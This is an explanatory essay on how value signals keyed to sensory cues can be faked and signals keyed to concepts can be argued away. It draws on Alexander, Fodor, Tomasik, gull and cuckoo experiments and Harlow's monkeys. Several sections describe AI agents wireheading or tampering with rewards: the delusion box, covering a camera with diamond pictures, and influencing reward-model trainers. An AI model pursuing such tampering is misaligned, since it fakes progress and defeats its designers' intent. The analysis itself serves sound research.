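# Grounding an Insulated Value Signal: Sensory Cues That Can Be Faked and Concepts That Can Be Argued Away

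## What an insulated value signal is and why a mind might need one

A value signal is a quantity inside an agent that measures how good the agent's situation or plan is and shapes what the agent learns and does. Examples include pain, which is a negative signal, and the reward number that trains a game-playing program. Some value signals are insulated, meaning the agent's other beliefs cannot freely change them. For example, a burnt hand keeps hurting even if the person is sure the pain serves no further purpose.

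A woman might have a value signal that represents "I am loved and safe". It rises when she is among people who care for her and falls when she is alone or in danger, and she tends to repeat whatever made it rise. Human brains may have one such signal or a loose family of them, but either way the signal needs an input. It might respond to cues, simple sensory features that a fixed detector can recognise, such as a smiling face, a soft voice or warm skin. Or it might respond to a concept, a category in her world model, which is her learned picture of how things are and what will follow. "Being loved" is a concept because no single sensory feature defines it. A sister who has not phoned for a month may love her dearly, while a swindler may smile at her all evening, and telling the two cases apart takes a good deal of knowledge about both people. A signal that depends on a concept also needs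 a readout, a mapping from activity in the world model to a level of the signal. Either kind of input can mislead the signal, because cues can be faked and concepts can be argued away.

### Lions and unpaid taxes

In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives a simple example of why a mind might insulate one thing from another. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from outcomes. When a plan turns out better than expected, the agent does more of that sort of thing, and when it turns out worse, the agent does less. Someone who meets lions in Lion Country and barely survives should become less inclined to visit. The same rule produces a limp after a foot injury, because pain weakens the motor habits behind a normal walk.

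The same rule would ruin the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes take in. When it classifies a shape as a lion, the person has to run for her life, which is unpleasant. Under the rule, her visual cortex should then classify shapes as lions less often. It would eventually stop recognising lions, so she would not run from one and would be killed. Alexander concludes that there are roughly two types of brain region. Behavioural regions choose what to do, and they improve by learning from pleasant or unpleasant results. Epistemic regions work out what is there, and they don't learn this way because it would ruin them.

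Several readers thought he had added up the rewards wrongly, and he printed their objections in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. Death is far worse than a spoiled afternoon, so a learner that maximises its total reward would put up with the sight of the lion. One commenter added that reinforcement learning compares actions given the state the agent is already in. If there is a lion, running is better than standing still, and the true belief about the lion earns the most reward.

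Alexander's reply is a thought experiment about an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day and never sells. A green arrow pointing up makes him feel rich, a red one pointing down makes him feel poor, and he never suffers later for misreading the arrow (in one version a truck kills him before he can cash in). Although every green arrow has felt better than every red one, he does not start hallucinating green arrows. Alexander admits that this does not prove that reward never reaches the visual cortex. Reward may shape vision only at the level of broad principles, where any change large enough to make a red arrow look green would also damage his sight in other ways. Still, something keeps the investor's wishes from changing the colour he sees, and it cannot be distant consequences, because the story has none.

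Another commenter proposed, more specifically, that the inferotemporal cortex, a visual area, may well learn from its own reward signal, which rises when something scary or exciting is happening. Spotting a lion would therefore be rewarded in that area. On this view, other regions make decisions such as whether to open an email, and those regions learn from the main signal for whether life is going well.

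The lion example is about protecting perception from value, whereas an insulated value signal needs protecting from belief. Suppose the woman could raise her "loved and safe" signal by deciding that everyone adores her. The decision would feel good, so she would make it again, and the signal would soon measure how well she can persuade herself. Either protection would break this loop, the first by keeping reward from shaping what she perceives and concludes, and the second by keeping her conclusions from setting the reward.

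Real minds seem to be only partly insulated from reward. Alexander imagines someone who sees a big yellowish blob at the edge of her vision. To learn whether it is a lion she has to turn her head, and unpleasant results can discourage a behaviour like that. Most people would turn anyway, but the case resembles one in which people do fail to look. They suspect that they are behind on their taxes, dread opening the program that would show this, and put it off while their finances get worse. Alexander suggests, speculatively, that an activity as novel as doing taxes is spread over both kinds of brain architecture. It cannot be wholly open to reward, or people could train themselves to feel certain that they had paid, whatever the tax office told them. But if it is 5% open to reward, that could be enough to teach them not to look.

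According to Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, motivated reasoning happens when a mind uses partly reinforceable machinery to find facts. What a person would like to be true then steers their inference, attention or search for evidence. One of his examples of a comfortable lie is "my wife isn't cheating on me".

The unopened tax letter has more ordinary explanations. One commenter in Astral Codex Ten's follow-up thinks people reason well enough about such letters but hate them more than the contents warrant. Others point to timing. Someone with a mistaken belief about a lion finds out within a minute, whereas a taxpayer can avoid the truth for years. If timing is what matters, the belief "I am loved" is vulnerable in much the same way as beliefs about taxes, because the evidence arrives slowly and can be read in many ways.

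### The drive for security

If the AI researcher Richard Ngo is right about human motivation, a great deal depends on such a signal being correct. A later essay in *Replacing Fear*, the sequence that opens with *From fear to excitement* (Ngo, 2023), argues that people pursue safety and love as a single thing, which he calls security. For most of human history, children depended on the adults around them to survive, and an adult excluded from the tribe was likely to die. He thinks human brains are therefore primed to treat danger and rejection as the same threat. Children learn strategies for staying secure, above all being "good" in whatever way wins the group's approval, and they carry these strategies into adult life, where many no longer fit.

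Ngo's examples show how strong he thinks the drive is. Girls starve themselves because part of their brain is convinced that thinner girls get more love. Adults who could now leave an abusive relationship are slow to do so because they decided decades ago that they were helpless. Some of these convictions also grow stronger when acting on them fails. A girl who believes that being skinnier will make people love her gets skinnier, finds that nothing has changed, and concludes that she is not skinny enough yet.

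Ngo warns that the evolutionary part of this story is very hard to falsify, because people can connect almost any goal to almost any bad experience and sometimes invent childhood memories entirely. His confidence rests mostly on personal experience and on therapeutic techniques that seem to help others, and he concedes that a technique may work even if the theory behind it is wrong. The account is therefore weak evidence about how brains are built, and is more useful for showing the harm a wrong signal can do. A false reading of "loved and safe" can keep an adult frightened for years among people who wish her well, or keep her with someone who will hurt her.

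### Fear of a gentle dog

Insulation is familiar from everyday emotions. Suppose a man knows his neighbour's dog well. It has never shown him any aggression, its owner vouches for it, and he is fully convinced that it is gentle. Yet when he sees it across the street, he trembles and goes another way. Philosophers call this recalcitrant emotion, a feeling that persists even though it conflicts with the person's considered belief. The woman in the running example is in the same state when she has excellent evidence that her friends love her, accepts all of it, and still feels unloved.

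The standard vocabulary for such separations comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that parts of the mind are modules, special-purpose mechanisms that work largely on their own, and that perhaps their most important feature is "informational encapsulation." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) defines a system as informationally encapsulated to the extent that, while processing its inputs, it can use only those inputs and its own database, not information stored elsewhere in the mind.

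Fodor's best illustration is the blink. You may know that an old friend would never put a finger in your eye, but if he jabs one close enough and fast enough you will blink, because the reflex has no access to what you know about his character. He argued that perception is more sophisticated than a reflex but often just as closed to what we know and want. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you have measured them, even if you want the illusion to go away. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) draws the same moral as the lion example: "Prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals." He did not think a whole mind should be encapsulated, though. Fast perceptual systems accept false alarms in order to miss nothing, and slower, better-informed thinking has to temper what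 they deliver.

The definition says "to the extent that" because insulation comes in degrees. Fodor wrote that modularity ought to "admit of degrees", and the evidence supports this. When people listen to "The *eel is on the axle", with a cough in place of the missing sound, they hear "wheel". If "axle" is changed to "orange", they hear "peel", so context affects speech perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion also varies with age and culture, and some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari are nearly immune to it. A person's current beliefs cannot remove the illusion, but years of experience, probably in childhood, can affect how strong it is.

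Strictly, the insulation of a value signal is closest to a weaker property called cognitive impenetrability, which requires only that beliefs and desires do not directly influence a system. Speech perception might be impenetrable in this sense even though it uses the sight of the speaker's lips as well as sound. Similarly, a "loved and safe" signal could draw on many sources and still count as insulated, as long as the woman cannot set it just by deciding to.

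The stubbornness of the frightened man's fear is, on its own, poor evidence for an encapsulated fear system. Many emotions do follow belief. Someone who is furious that a friend has stolen his car usually stops being furious on learning that the car is where he left it. Beliefs can also be as stubborn as fears. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read invented news reports about a warehouse fire, one of which placed cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire began. The experimenters then told them that the room had held no such things. Over 90% remembered the correction and said that they accepted it, but about 90% still used the paint and the gas when they answered questions about the fire. Since a belief can fail to change other beliefs, its failure to change a fear doesn't show that the fear is shielded from beliefs.

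### Protection or by-product

The warehouse result fits a rival explanation of why minds contain barriers. Alexander's *Mental Mountains* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) discusses the case of Richard, from the therapy book *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*. Richard had good ideas in meetings at work but was too afraid to voice them. His father had never stopped talking, and everybody hated him for it. The therapist conjectured that as a boy Richard had learned a rule like "talking makes people hate you". Richard came to agree that his fear had to do with his father, but he remained just as anxious.

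Richard even remembered evidence against the rule. A colleague had once proposed an idea that Richard had kept to himself, and the whole room had admired it. Yet that memory had never changed the rule. The book's method is to have the patient hold the fear and the contrary memory in mind together, as vividly as possible, until the memory corrects the fear. (Alexander mocks the miraculous cures that such books report, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the theory than as evidence that the therapy works.) Alexander pictures the mind as a set of valleys separated by high mountains, where news from one valley seldom reaches the next. In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *The First Canal Paper*, he notes that computational psychiatrists now discuss this family of ideas as "canalization".

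Alexander argues that the mountains exist because generalising is hard. Suppose that Goofus is always mean to you and Gallant is nearly always kind, but one day Gallant, in a red shirt, loses his temper and curses at you. It would be a mistake to conclude that Gallant is mean when he wears red. But a learner that resists such splits too firmly will also fail to distinguish Goofus from Gallant, and will decide that people in general are moderately nice. Any workable compromise leaves many local rules, with borders that evidence from neighbouring rules does not cross. This is often useful. Alexander lived in Japan for a few years, and when he returned to the United States his Japanese expectations and manners dropped away without effort, except for a habit of bowing when anyone handed him something. On this account, the border that kept punctual Japanese subways from distorting his expectations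 of American ones is the same kind of thing as the border around Richard's fear.

In this account, the barriers are a by-product of learning from few examples and could fall anywhere, and nothing protects a value signal from wishful thinking. Richard's case cannot settle which explanation is right, because a protective barrier would also have blocked his good evidence, which it could not distinguish from a comforting story. The emotionally neutral cases are more informative. Nobody has a stake in the paint cans, so a barrier there has nothing to protect, and the by-product account explains it easily. The account does much less to explain the blink, or why the investor's arrow stays red however often he would have enjoyed seeing it green.

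Minds probably contain both kinds of barrier, and either may explain why a given stubborn feeling persists. The difference should show up over time. A barrier that exists because the agent has not yet connected two contexts should give way once the agent connects them, as Richard's therapist hoped, whereas the blink will persist however much the person reflects on the friend's good character.

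## The argument step by step

Let *s* be the state of the world, including the fact the woman cares about, which is whether anyone loves her. Let *o* be her sensory input at a given moment, which consists of the faces, voices and touches that reach her. Let *z* be her learned internal state, which is the activity in her world model after she combines those sensations with what she remembers and infers. Her value signal is then either f(*o*), a fixed function of sensory input, or g(*z*), a readout of her concepts. A signal that depended on *s* itself would serve her better, but she can't have one because no sense organ detects whether she is loved.

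No single text appears to state the whole argument. Its parts come from AI research on agents that tamper with their own rewards, from the philosophy of perception, and from economic models of wishful thinking. An essay on wireheading by Tomasik (2014) comes closest. He uses the term to mean an organism faking its own reward signals. He notes that an agent can do this through its inputs or, if its rewards depend on beliefs (such as the belief that it is loved), by changing those beliefs. But he doesn't present the two routes as a dilemma for an insulated signal, and he suspects, without much confidence, that wireheading is uncommon.

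### Four premises

The argument rests on these claims:

1. The signal can depend only on something inside the agent.
2. Sensory features do not settle whether the valued fact holds.
3. The agent's concepts depend on inference and learning, which its motives can influence.
4. The agent searches for whatever raises the signal.

It is almost a truism that the signal depends on something internal. The essay *Social drives 1* points out that cheese is not itself a reward; eating it triggers reward signals in a hungry mouse's brain. The computer scientist Hibbard (2011) gives another example in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He can't see his dogs as he writes, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen. Since he can't hear them, he believes they are resting and judges that they are reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs, but his judgement depends on his mental model of them, so if they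 had slipped out of the back door, he would have been just as content until he found out.

A signal that shapes a person's learning needs some internal stand-in for the facts she cares about, even if she wants things in the world rather than activity in her head. De Font Reaulx describes a view on which reward is the satisfaction of goals a person has acquired, such as proving the Goldbach conjecture or seeing her children flourish. On that view, a mathematician whose proof has a subtle error gets no reward, however pleased she is. This may well be right about what she wants, but her brain can't adjust to an error that nothing in it has registered.

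The claim about sensory features is easy to prove when two states of the world produce the same *o*. Suppose that in one a friend is smiling at the woman, and in the other she is watching a very good recording of that smile. Then f(*o*) is the same in both, whatever f is. Tasomik's example is a convincing artificial sweetener, which taste alone can't distinguish from sugar. This holds even if cues are usually right. In a village without screens, a smile may be an excellent sign of affection. The premise is only that the cue and the fact can occur separately, and the argument then needs someone who can make that happen.

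A signal that depended on a long record of sensations and actions could distinguish more cases. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers the extreme version, a reward function over the agent's whole history. If some fixed course of action reliably does the job, such a function can give reward only as long as the agent has followed that course, so faking earns nothing. In the paper's toy world, where an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, the function rewards one step up, then steps to the right, then stopping. The paper concedes that this isn't much use, because anyone who could write the function could usually program the behaviour directly. Love is harder still, because nobody could list in advance the sequences of sensations that amount to being loved.

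The premise about motives is the most open to dispute of the four. Tomasik himself stresses that beliefs are hard to fake. An animal running from a predator can't easily convince itself that it's relaxing on a beach, and he thinks much of romance is hard to wirehead because people can't force themselves to believe that someone loves them. Minds also have good reason to keep reward from influencing perception, as in the lion example.

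But looking is an action that reward can discourage, as it does when the taxpayer puts off opening the program. Premise 3 requires only this indirect influence. Tomasik mentions people who join a cult expecting its members to persuade them, or who go to their favourite news source to have a troubling fact debunked. Similarly, the woman might reread her affectionate letters and leave the cool ones in the drawer. She would then be too confident, even if she reasoned perfectly well from what she had read.

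Some economists assume a more direct influence. In *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (2024), a decision-maker starts with a prior belief, then chooses an action and a new belief together to do as well as possible according to the new belief, subject to a penalty for distorting the old one. There is no penalty as long as the new probability of each state, divided by the old one, lies between 0 and 1/(1 − α), where α is a parameter of the model. Suppose the woman starts out 30% sure that she is loved, and α is two-thirds. The upper limit is then 3, so she can move to 90% without penalty. Her probability of being unloved drops from 70% to 10%, which is also allowed because the lower limit of 0 lets her play down bad news as much as she likes. The argument only needs α to be above zero in some domain where the agent has something to gain. People don't literally choose their beliefs this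 way, and how far their motives shift their beliefs is a question for experiments.

The search in premise 4 doesn't have to be deliberate. A value signal shapes what an agent learns and does, so an agent that merely repeats whatever last raised the signal is already searching. Tomasik pictures a light-seeking robot that ends up pressed against a lightbulb forever. He describes wishful thinking similarly, as stumbling on happy beliefs and then holding on to them.

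### How each kind of signal fails

Suppose the signal is f(*o*). In some states of the world, the cue is present without the affection, and the agent will drift towards those states whenever they are easier to reach than affection.

The extreme case is the delusion box, which Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, introduced to give an agent direct control over its own inputs. Besides acting on the world in the ordinary way, the agent chooses a function *d*, and instead of the observation *o*ₑ that the environment sends, it receives *d*(*o*ₑ). Hibbard summarises their argument for an agent that learns from reward. Let the highest possible reward be 1, which the box can supply all the time, and let *r* be the average reward of living without the box, which is less than 1. The agent isn't sure that the box exists and gives it probability *P*. Then the value of using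 the box is at least *P*, and the value of not using it is at most *rP* + (1 − *P*). So the agent will use the box once *P* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*). If honest living earns 0.5 on average, two-thirds confidence is enough, and the agent can become more confident by exploring. (Hibbard notes that these arguments fall short of complete proofs.)

One natural deterrent is that an agent that fakes its observations also blinds itself, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that it may need the information for other purposes. A woman wearing goggles that showed her only smiling faces could not see to cross the road. The deterrent fails if the signal has its own sensors, separate from the ones she uses to get around, and it is weak if she watches the recording only in the evenings.

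Now suppose the signal is g(*z*). The recording is useless unless it fools her, which is why Hibbard proposed signals of this type as a cure for the delusion box. He says he can watch a film without being deluded because he knows that films are make-believe, so the film updates his model of make-believe worlds but not his model of the real one. But the woman can now raise the signal by changing *z* without changing *s*, and she will tend to do so whenever this is easier than winning someone's affection.

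Hibbard's agent is less exposed to this than she is, because it forms beliefs by a formula that human inference doesn't follow. Its world model is the program *q* that maximizes the probability of the agent's history given *q* times the prior probability of *q*. The agent's preferences are not part of that product, so they can affect the model only through the history, which depends partly on what the agent chose to do and look at.

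### Why insulation makes the choice harder

Either failure can occur in an agent with no insulation, but in an insulated agent, knowledge can't correct it. The woman may know that the smiling face is a recording, but that knowledge is part of *z*, and f depends only on *o*. She is in the same position as the man who trembled at a dog he knew to be gentle.

If we fix this by letting her knowledge cancel the cue, comforting thoughts can cancel cues too. A channel that carries "that is only a recording" can also carry "he was only cold because he is shy". Both thoughts are activity in *z*, and nothing in that activity distinguishes knowledge from comfort. A mechanism that could reliably tell them apart would already detect whether she was loved, so she could use it as her value signal.

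This also shows that g(*z*) can be insulated only in a limited sense. Evolution or a designer might fix the mapping g so firmly that she can't decide to count being envied as being loved. But g would still take her beliefs as input, and she could still talk herself into thinking that her colleagues adore her. How well such a signal resists her wishes therefore depends on how hard it is to shift her beliefs about the particular concept it uses.

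### The friendship, the recording and the rehearsal

To illustrate the conflict with simple, made-up numbers, suppose the signal assigns affection a value of 10, and the woman subtracts the effort an evening's activity takes. The cue-keyed signal assigns the full 10 if its cue fires, while the concept-keyed signal assigns 10 times her degree of belief that she is loved.

She has three options. She can tend a friendship, which takes 3 units of effort and succeeds with probability 0.8. If it succeeds, her friend's smile fires the cue and she is certain that she is loved; if it fails, neither happens. She can play a recording of smiling faces, which takes 1 unit of effort and always fires the cue, but leaves her belief at its initial 0.3. Or she can sit alone and rehearse reasons why people must love her, which takes 1 unit of effort and doesn't fire the cue, but raises her belief to 0.9.

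| Option | Cue-keyed signal | Concept-keyed signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tend the friendship | 10 × 0.8 − 3 = 5 | 10 × 0.8 − 3 = 5 |
| Play the recording | 10 × 1 − 1 = 9 | 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2 |
| Rehearse the reasons | 10 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 10 × 0.9 − 1 = 8 |

She plays the recording if her signal is cue-keyed and rehearses if it is concept-keyed. If 0.3 is an accurate estimate of her chance of being loved when she does nothing about it, a signal that tracked whether she is actually loved would score seeing her friend at 5 and the other two options at 2 each, so she would go to see her friend.

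Making friendship more reliable doesn't help. Even if it always succeeded, it would score 7 on both signals, below the counterfeits' 9 and 8, because the counterfeits take so little effort. The recording would have to take more than 5 units of effort before the friend scored higher on the cue-keyed signal. The rehearsal doesn't have to be very convincing either, since it beats the friendship if it lifts her belief above 0.6. A longer horizon doesn't fix the cue-keyed signal, because the recording will trigger the cue every evening for as long as the machine works.

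The score of 8 for rehearsal assumes that she rates an option by what the signal will be afterwards. If she instead used her current estimate of the probability that she would really be loved after an evening of rehearsing, the estimate would be 0.3 and the score 2. Tomasik recommends building AI systems that plan in this second way, which amounts to denying premise 4. Each signal also gives a low score to the counterfeit that the other scores highly, which makes combining them appealing.

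### Three failures that look alike

An outside observer can see only that the signal is high when it should be low. The cause may lie at any of three points between the world and the signal.

When an input is faked, the problem is in *o*. The recording is one example, and the swindler who smiles at her all evening is another. She needn't search for anything in his case, because he does the searching. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives a third example. In one version of its toy world, the reward depends on how many diamonds the agent appears to have in the goal area. The agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens, and it earns the most by covering its whole view with them and then visiting the goal area.

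In a biased inference, *o* may be genuine, but the woman makes a mistake in inferring *z* from it. Every letter she rereads is real, and she is misled by her choice of which ones to reread, or by the excuses she makes for the letters that stopped coming.

In an innocent change of concepts, *z* changes because she has learned something, not through fakery or wishful thinking, and the old readout no longer fits it. The same paper gives an example in which an old predictive model represents 90% confidence in a certain state as (0.9, 0.1), while a new one represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A readout that multiplies the first number by 10 gives 9 with the old model and 1 with the new one, although neither the world nor the agent's confidence has changed. Or suppose that at twenty the woman has a single concept of being loved that covers both patient care and anxious attention, and that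 at forty she distinguishes them. If the readout happens to stay attached to anxious attention, her signal will rise for a jealous husband, even though she now understands people better.

A friend could tell these cases apart by questioning her closely. She would say at once that the recording was just a recording, but she would defend a false belief about the letters. She might say nothing false about the jealous husband, and be puzzled that she felt so safe with him.

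AI research usually classifies these cases differently, by which part of the machinery the agent interferes with. A survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), distinguishes wireheading (in the narrow sense of rewriting the reward function's code), feedback tampering (influencing the users who train a learned reward model), and input tampering. This classification has no category for a concept that shifts innocently. Also, because the inputs to g(*z*) are beliefs, "input tampering" could cover both a fake smile and a biased inference. The difference matters here because better knowledge protects a concept-keyed signal from the fake smile, but not from an inference that has already corrupted that knowledge.

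An agent can also make ordinary mistakes. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. A concept-keyed signal inherits all such errors, but an agent with no stake in the error will usually welcome correction.

### Two ends of a scale

Cue and concept roughly cover the options. Anything inside the agent that the signal could depend on is either sensory input (including sensations from the body, such as a full stomach), something the agent has learned to compute from its inputs and actions, or a mixture of the two. The line between them is less sharp than the symbols suggest, though. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* observes that a belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises. So g(*z*) is a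 function of past sensations and actions, and in principle a fixed detector with a long enough memory could compute the same thing. The difference is that evolution or a designer settles f in advance, while the agent learns *z* itself, which makes *z* far better informed but also means the agent's motives can influence it.

There are many positions in between. Fodor said perception might have access to none, some, or all of a person's background knowledge, and he thought "some" was most likely because illusions persist. A value signal could have the same three arrangements, and Tomasik describes the middle one when he returns to the example of sugar. The network that makes sugar taste good is already a very simple model of the world. A richer model also represents the existence of artificial sweeteners, the word "artificial" on this packet, and the general accuracy of labels. Each addition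 makes it possible to detect a fake that the simpler model missed. It also creates a new opportunity for wishful thinking, since a person who wants the sugar to be real can avoid reading the label.

Human valuation probably sits somewhere in this middle region. Burnston and Cohen, in *Perceptual Integration, Modularity, and Cognitive Penetration*, argue that sources of information interact significantly at every level of perception, which would make a pure f(*o*) rare. The philosopher Carruthers holds that people's evaluative beliefs readily shift their evaluative experience in both the short and long term, which would mean that the pleasure of a meal depends partly on what the diner believes about it. He explains this influence by hunter-gatherers' need to learn their tribe's values quickly, from tastes in food to fear of the local predators.

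Under the four premises, both failures are possible at the two ends of the scale, but the premises don't specify how bad the failures are in the middle. A signal there could be open to some fakery and self-persuasion and still work, as long as both were difficult enough. In the woman's case, every counterfeit would have to score below 5.

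## How crafted stimuli fool innate detectors in animals and people

A herring gull chick begs by pecking at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent responds by regurgitating food. Chicks do this before they could have learned what a parent looks like, so something in the brain must respond to features of the bill from the start. This innate detector works like f(*o*), the signal that depends only on sensory input. However, pecking is a behaviour rather than a value signal, and most of the animal evidence has this limitation, because an experimenter can count pecks but can't measure how good the bill seems to the chick.

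### A few features and a threshold

A fixed detector measures a few features, combines them into a score, and triggers a response when the score passes a threshold. Suppose a chick's detector scores redness from 0 to 10. Every bill its ancestors saw scored between 4 and 6, and everything else around the nest scored below 3. The rule "peck if the score is above 3, and peck faster the higher it is" would have made those ancestors peck at every bill and nothing else around the nest. But it also makes the chick peck fastest at an object that scores 10. Natural selection never corrected this, because no ancestor came across such an object.

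A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated input that draws a stronger response than the natural one. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, collects many examples. Female widowbirds respond more strongly to males whose tails an experimenter has lengthened. Female least auklets, which are small seabirds, prefer males with crests, although males of their species don't grow them. Females may prefer such exaggeration only up to a point, so a tail could presumably become too long.

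Some of these biases may be accidents of how a nervous system is built, and they stay hidden until the animal meets the right stimulus. Others may arise because the animal also uses the same detector for something else. For example, females of several fish species prefer red mates whether or not males of their own species are red, possibly because red also marks nutritious food.

Learned preferences can overshoot too. In peak shift, an animal learns that one stimulus brings a reward and a similar one doesn't. It then responds most strongly to a third stimulus, beyond the rewarded one and farther from the unrewarded one. A common explanation is that the animal's response reflects its attraction to the rewarded stimulus minus its aversion to the unrewarded one. As an invented example, suppose a bird gets food for pecking at a disc of size 10 and nothing for pecking at a disc of size 8. Its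 attraction is 10 at size 10 and falls by 2 with each step away. Its aversion is 9 at size 8 and falls by 3 with each step away, down to zero. Its net tendency to peck is then 10 − 3 = 7 at size 10, 8 − 0 = 8 at size 11, and 6 − 0 = 6 at size 12, so it pecks most at size 11, which it has never seen.

Ross-Smith notes that some researchers consider peak shift and supernormality essentially the same, differing only in how much they depend on experience. If they are right, exaggerated stimuli could still fool an agent that learned its detector during its lifetime.

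### Gull chicks, painted bills and giant eggs

In a famous experiment in the 1940s, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed young herring gull chicks cardboard models of a gull's head, whose yellow bills had patches in various colours and positions, and recorded how much the chicks pecked at each. In the original data, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, although textbooks report a preference for red. Tinbergen later attributed this result to a mistake in his method, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than any other, and he adjusted the figures.

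Tinbergen left his data sheets in Leiden, where they reached the biologist Carel ten Cate (Machteld 2013). Ten Cate found that Tinbergen's successive accounts of the experiment's method and results had drifted further and further from the sheets. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) first repeated the original procedure with replicas of the models, and again red did not come first. They then showed all the models equally often, which Tinbergen had described but never done. Red now came first, as Tinbergen had guessed, and the ranking of the other models stayed the same. The chicks do prefer red, but they lose interest in it if they see it too often.

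Another of Tinbergen's findings is a clearer case of a supernormal stimulus. He and Perdeck reported in 1950 that chicks peck faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near the end than at a parent's bill. They suggested that a newly hatched chick, crouching in the nest, sees the bill from below, which makes the red patch look elongated. Ross-Smith tested this on lesser black-backed gulls over three breeding seasons and found little support. Chicks of species with no red patch also respond to the rod, and the view from below doesn't explain the stripes.

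There was some evidence that the chicks may be mistaking the rod for food, such as a worm, rather than for a parent. They also chose food that was red, thin or striped, as worms and small fish often are. An earlier study had found that chicks make peeping calls at realistic model heads but stay fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is a mere by-product of the chick's nervous system.

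Incubating birds make similar errors about eggs. Researchers usually test this by placing model eggs close to a bird's nest and seeing which one it tries to retrieve or sit on. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), Tinbergen described oystercatchers that preferred a giant egg to one of their own size, and a clutch of five to their normal three. He also described ringed plovers that preferred eggs with black spots on white to eggs with their natural dark spots on pale brown. No oystercatcher could have laid the giant egg, but in nature a bigger egg is usually a healthier one, and nothing else that size was likely to turn up in the nest.

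Adult gulls also respond to the red patch. *Families on the spot* (2009) reports that yellow-legged gulls doubled their feeding effort when experimenters enlarged their partner's patch. The patch's pigments come from the diet, and Ross-Smith cites evidence that its size and colour reflect a gull's condition. Enlarging the patch did not change the bird's health, but its partner still worked harder.

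### The cuckoo's begging call

The common cuckoo fools reed warblers in the wild. It lays its egg in the warblers' nest, and the young cuckoo throws out the other eggs or chicks and grows up alone. The warblers then bring it as much food as they would bring to a whole brood of their own.

Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, first tested whether a cuckoo chick's size explains how much its warbler hosts feed it. They replaced warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick, each about as big as a young cuckoo. The warblers fed these chicks much less than they would feed a cuckoo, and about as much as a single chick of their own. The cuckoo's call was a better explanation. A single cuckoo makes about 5.6 calls a second, compared with about 0.3 for one warbler chick and up to about 3.6 for a whole brood. When the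 researchers played either cuckoo calls or warbler brood calls from a loudspeaker by the nest, the parents fed the lone blackbird or thrush as much as they would feed a cuckoo. Playing a single warbler chick's calls at ordinary nests made no difference, so the parents weren't simply responding to extra noise.

Not every exaggerated feature works. In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)*, Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) reddened the mouths of the hosts' own chicks, and robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave them no more food than the others. This went against the long-held assumption that hosts found the cuckoo's bright red mouth irresistible. Warblers combine what they see with what they hear, so the cuckoo uses its rapid call to make up for showing only one open mouth where a host brood would show four. Kilner told Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*,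 that she had wanted to know whether cuckoos had some special trick, and had found that they "just tap into the existing rules". Another species, Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, makes up for being alone by displaying bare patches of wing skin that look like extra mouths.

The warblers combine two cues, each of which carries some information about the chicks' hunger that the other lacks. But the cuckoo can fake one cue strongly enough to make up for a weak signal on the other. A detector that adds up its evidence can be fooled this way even if it has many inputs.

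### The cloth mother

The experiment closest to "I am loved and safe" is disturbing. The psychologist Harry Harlow took newborn monkeys from their mothers and gave them artificial ones. *The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) describes two warm artificial mothers, one made of a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other made of bare wire mesh. Eight infants each had access to both, but four got their milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire one.

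All the infants spent far more time on the cloth mother throughout 165 days of testing, even if the wire mother fed them. Infants that fed from the wire mother grew less interested in her as they got older. When a moving toy bear frightened the infants, they ran to the cloth mother regardless of which mother fed them. Most psychologists at the time held that infants come to love their mothers because mothers feed them. If that were true, the infants should have grown attached to whichever mother gave milk.

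Harlow also put four of the infants in a strange room for three minutes at a time. With the cloth mother there, they clung to her at first, but after a few sessions they used her as a base for exploring. Without her, they often froze, rocked or screamed, and their distress scores were twice as high. The wire mother did not help. Contact comfort, Harlow's term for the feel of something soft to cling to, seems to have given these infants a real sense of security.

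Softness alone did not calm the infants, though. The strange room always contained a cloth nappy, which the frightened infants often clutched, but it never calmed them. Infants raised with no artificial mother were slightly more upset with the cloth mother in the room than without her. The first infant in the programme had a mother whose head was a plain wooden ball, because Harlow hadn't had time to design a face. When the infant later received mothers with painted faces, it kept turning the heads round to see only the blank side. It had evidently learned what its mother looked like. The soft surface may have led the infants to form an attachment, but they became attached to a particular object.

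Harlow and Suomi (1970), in *Nature of love*, later varied the milk, face, surface, warmth and movement to help find out what a mother needed to have. They reported that a simplified cloth mother was more efficient at getting infants to cling.

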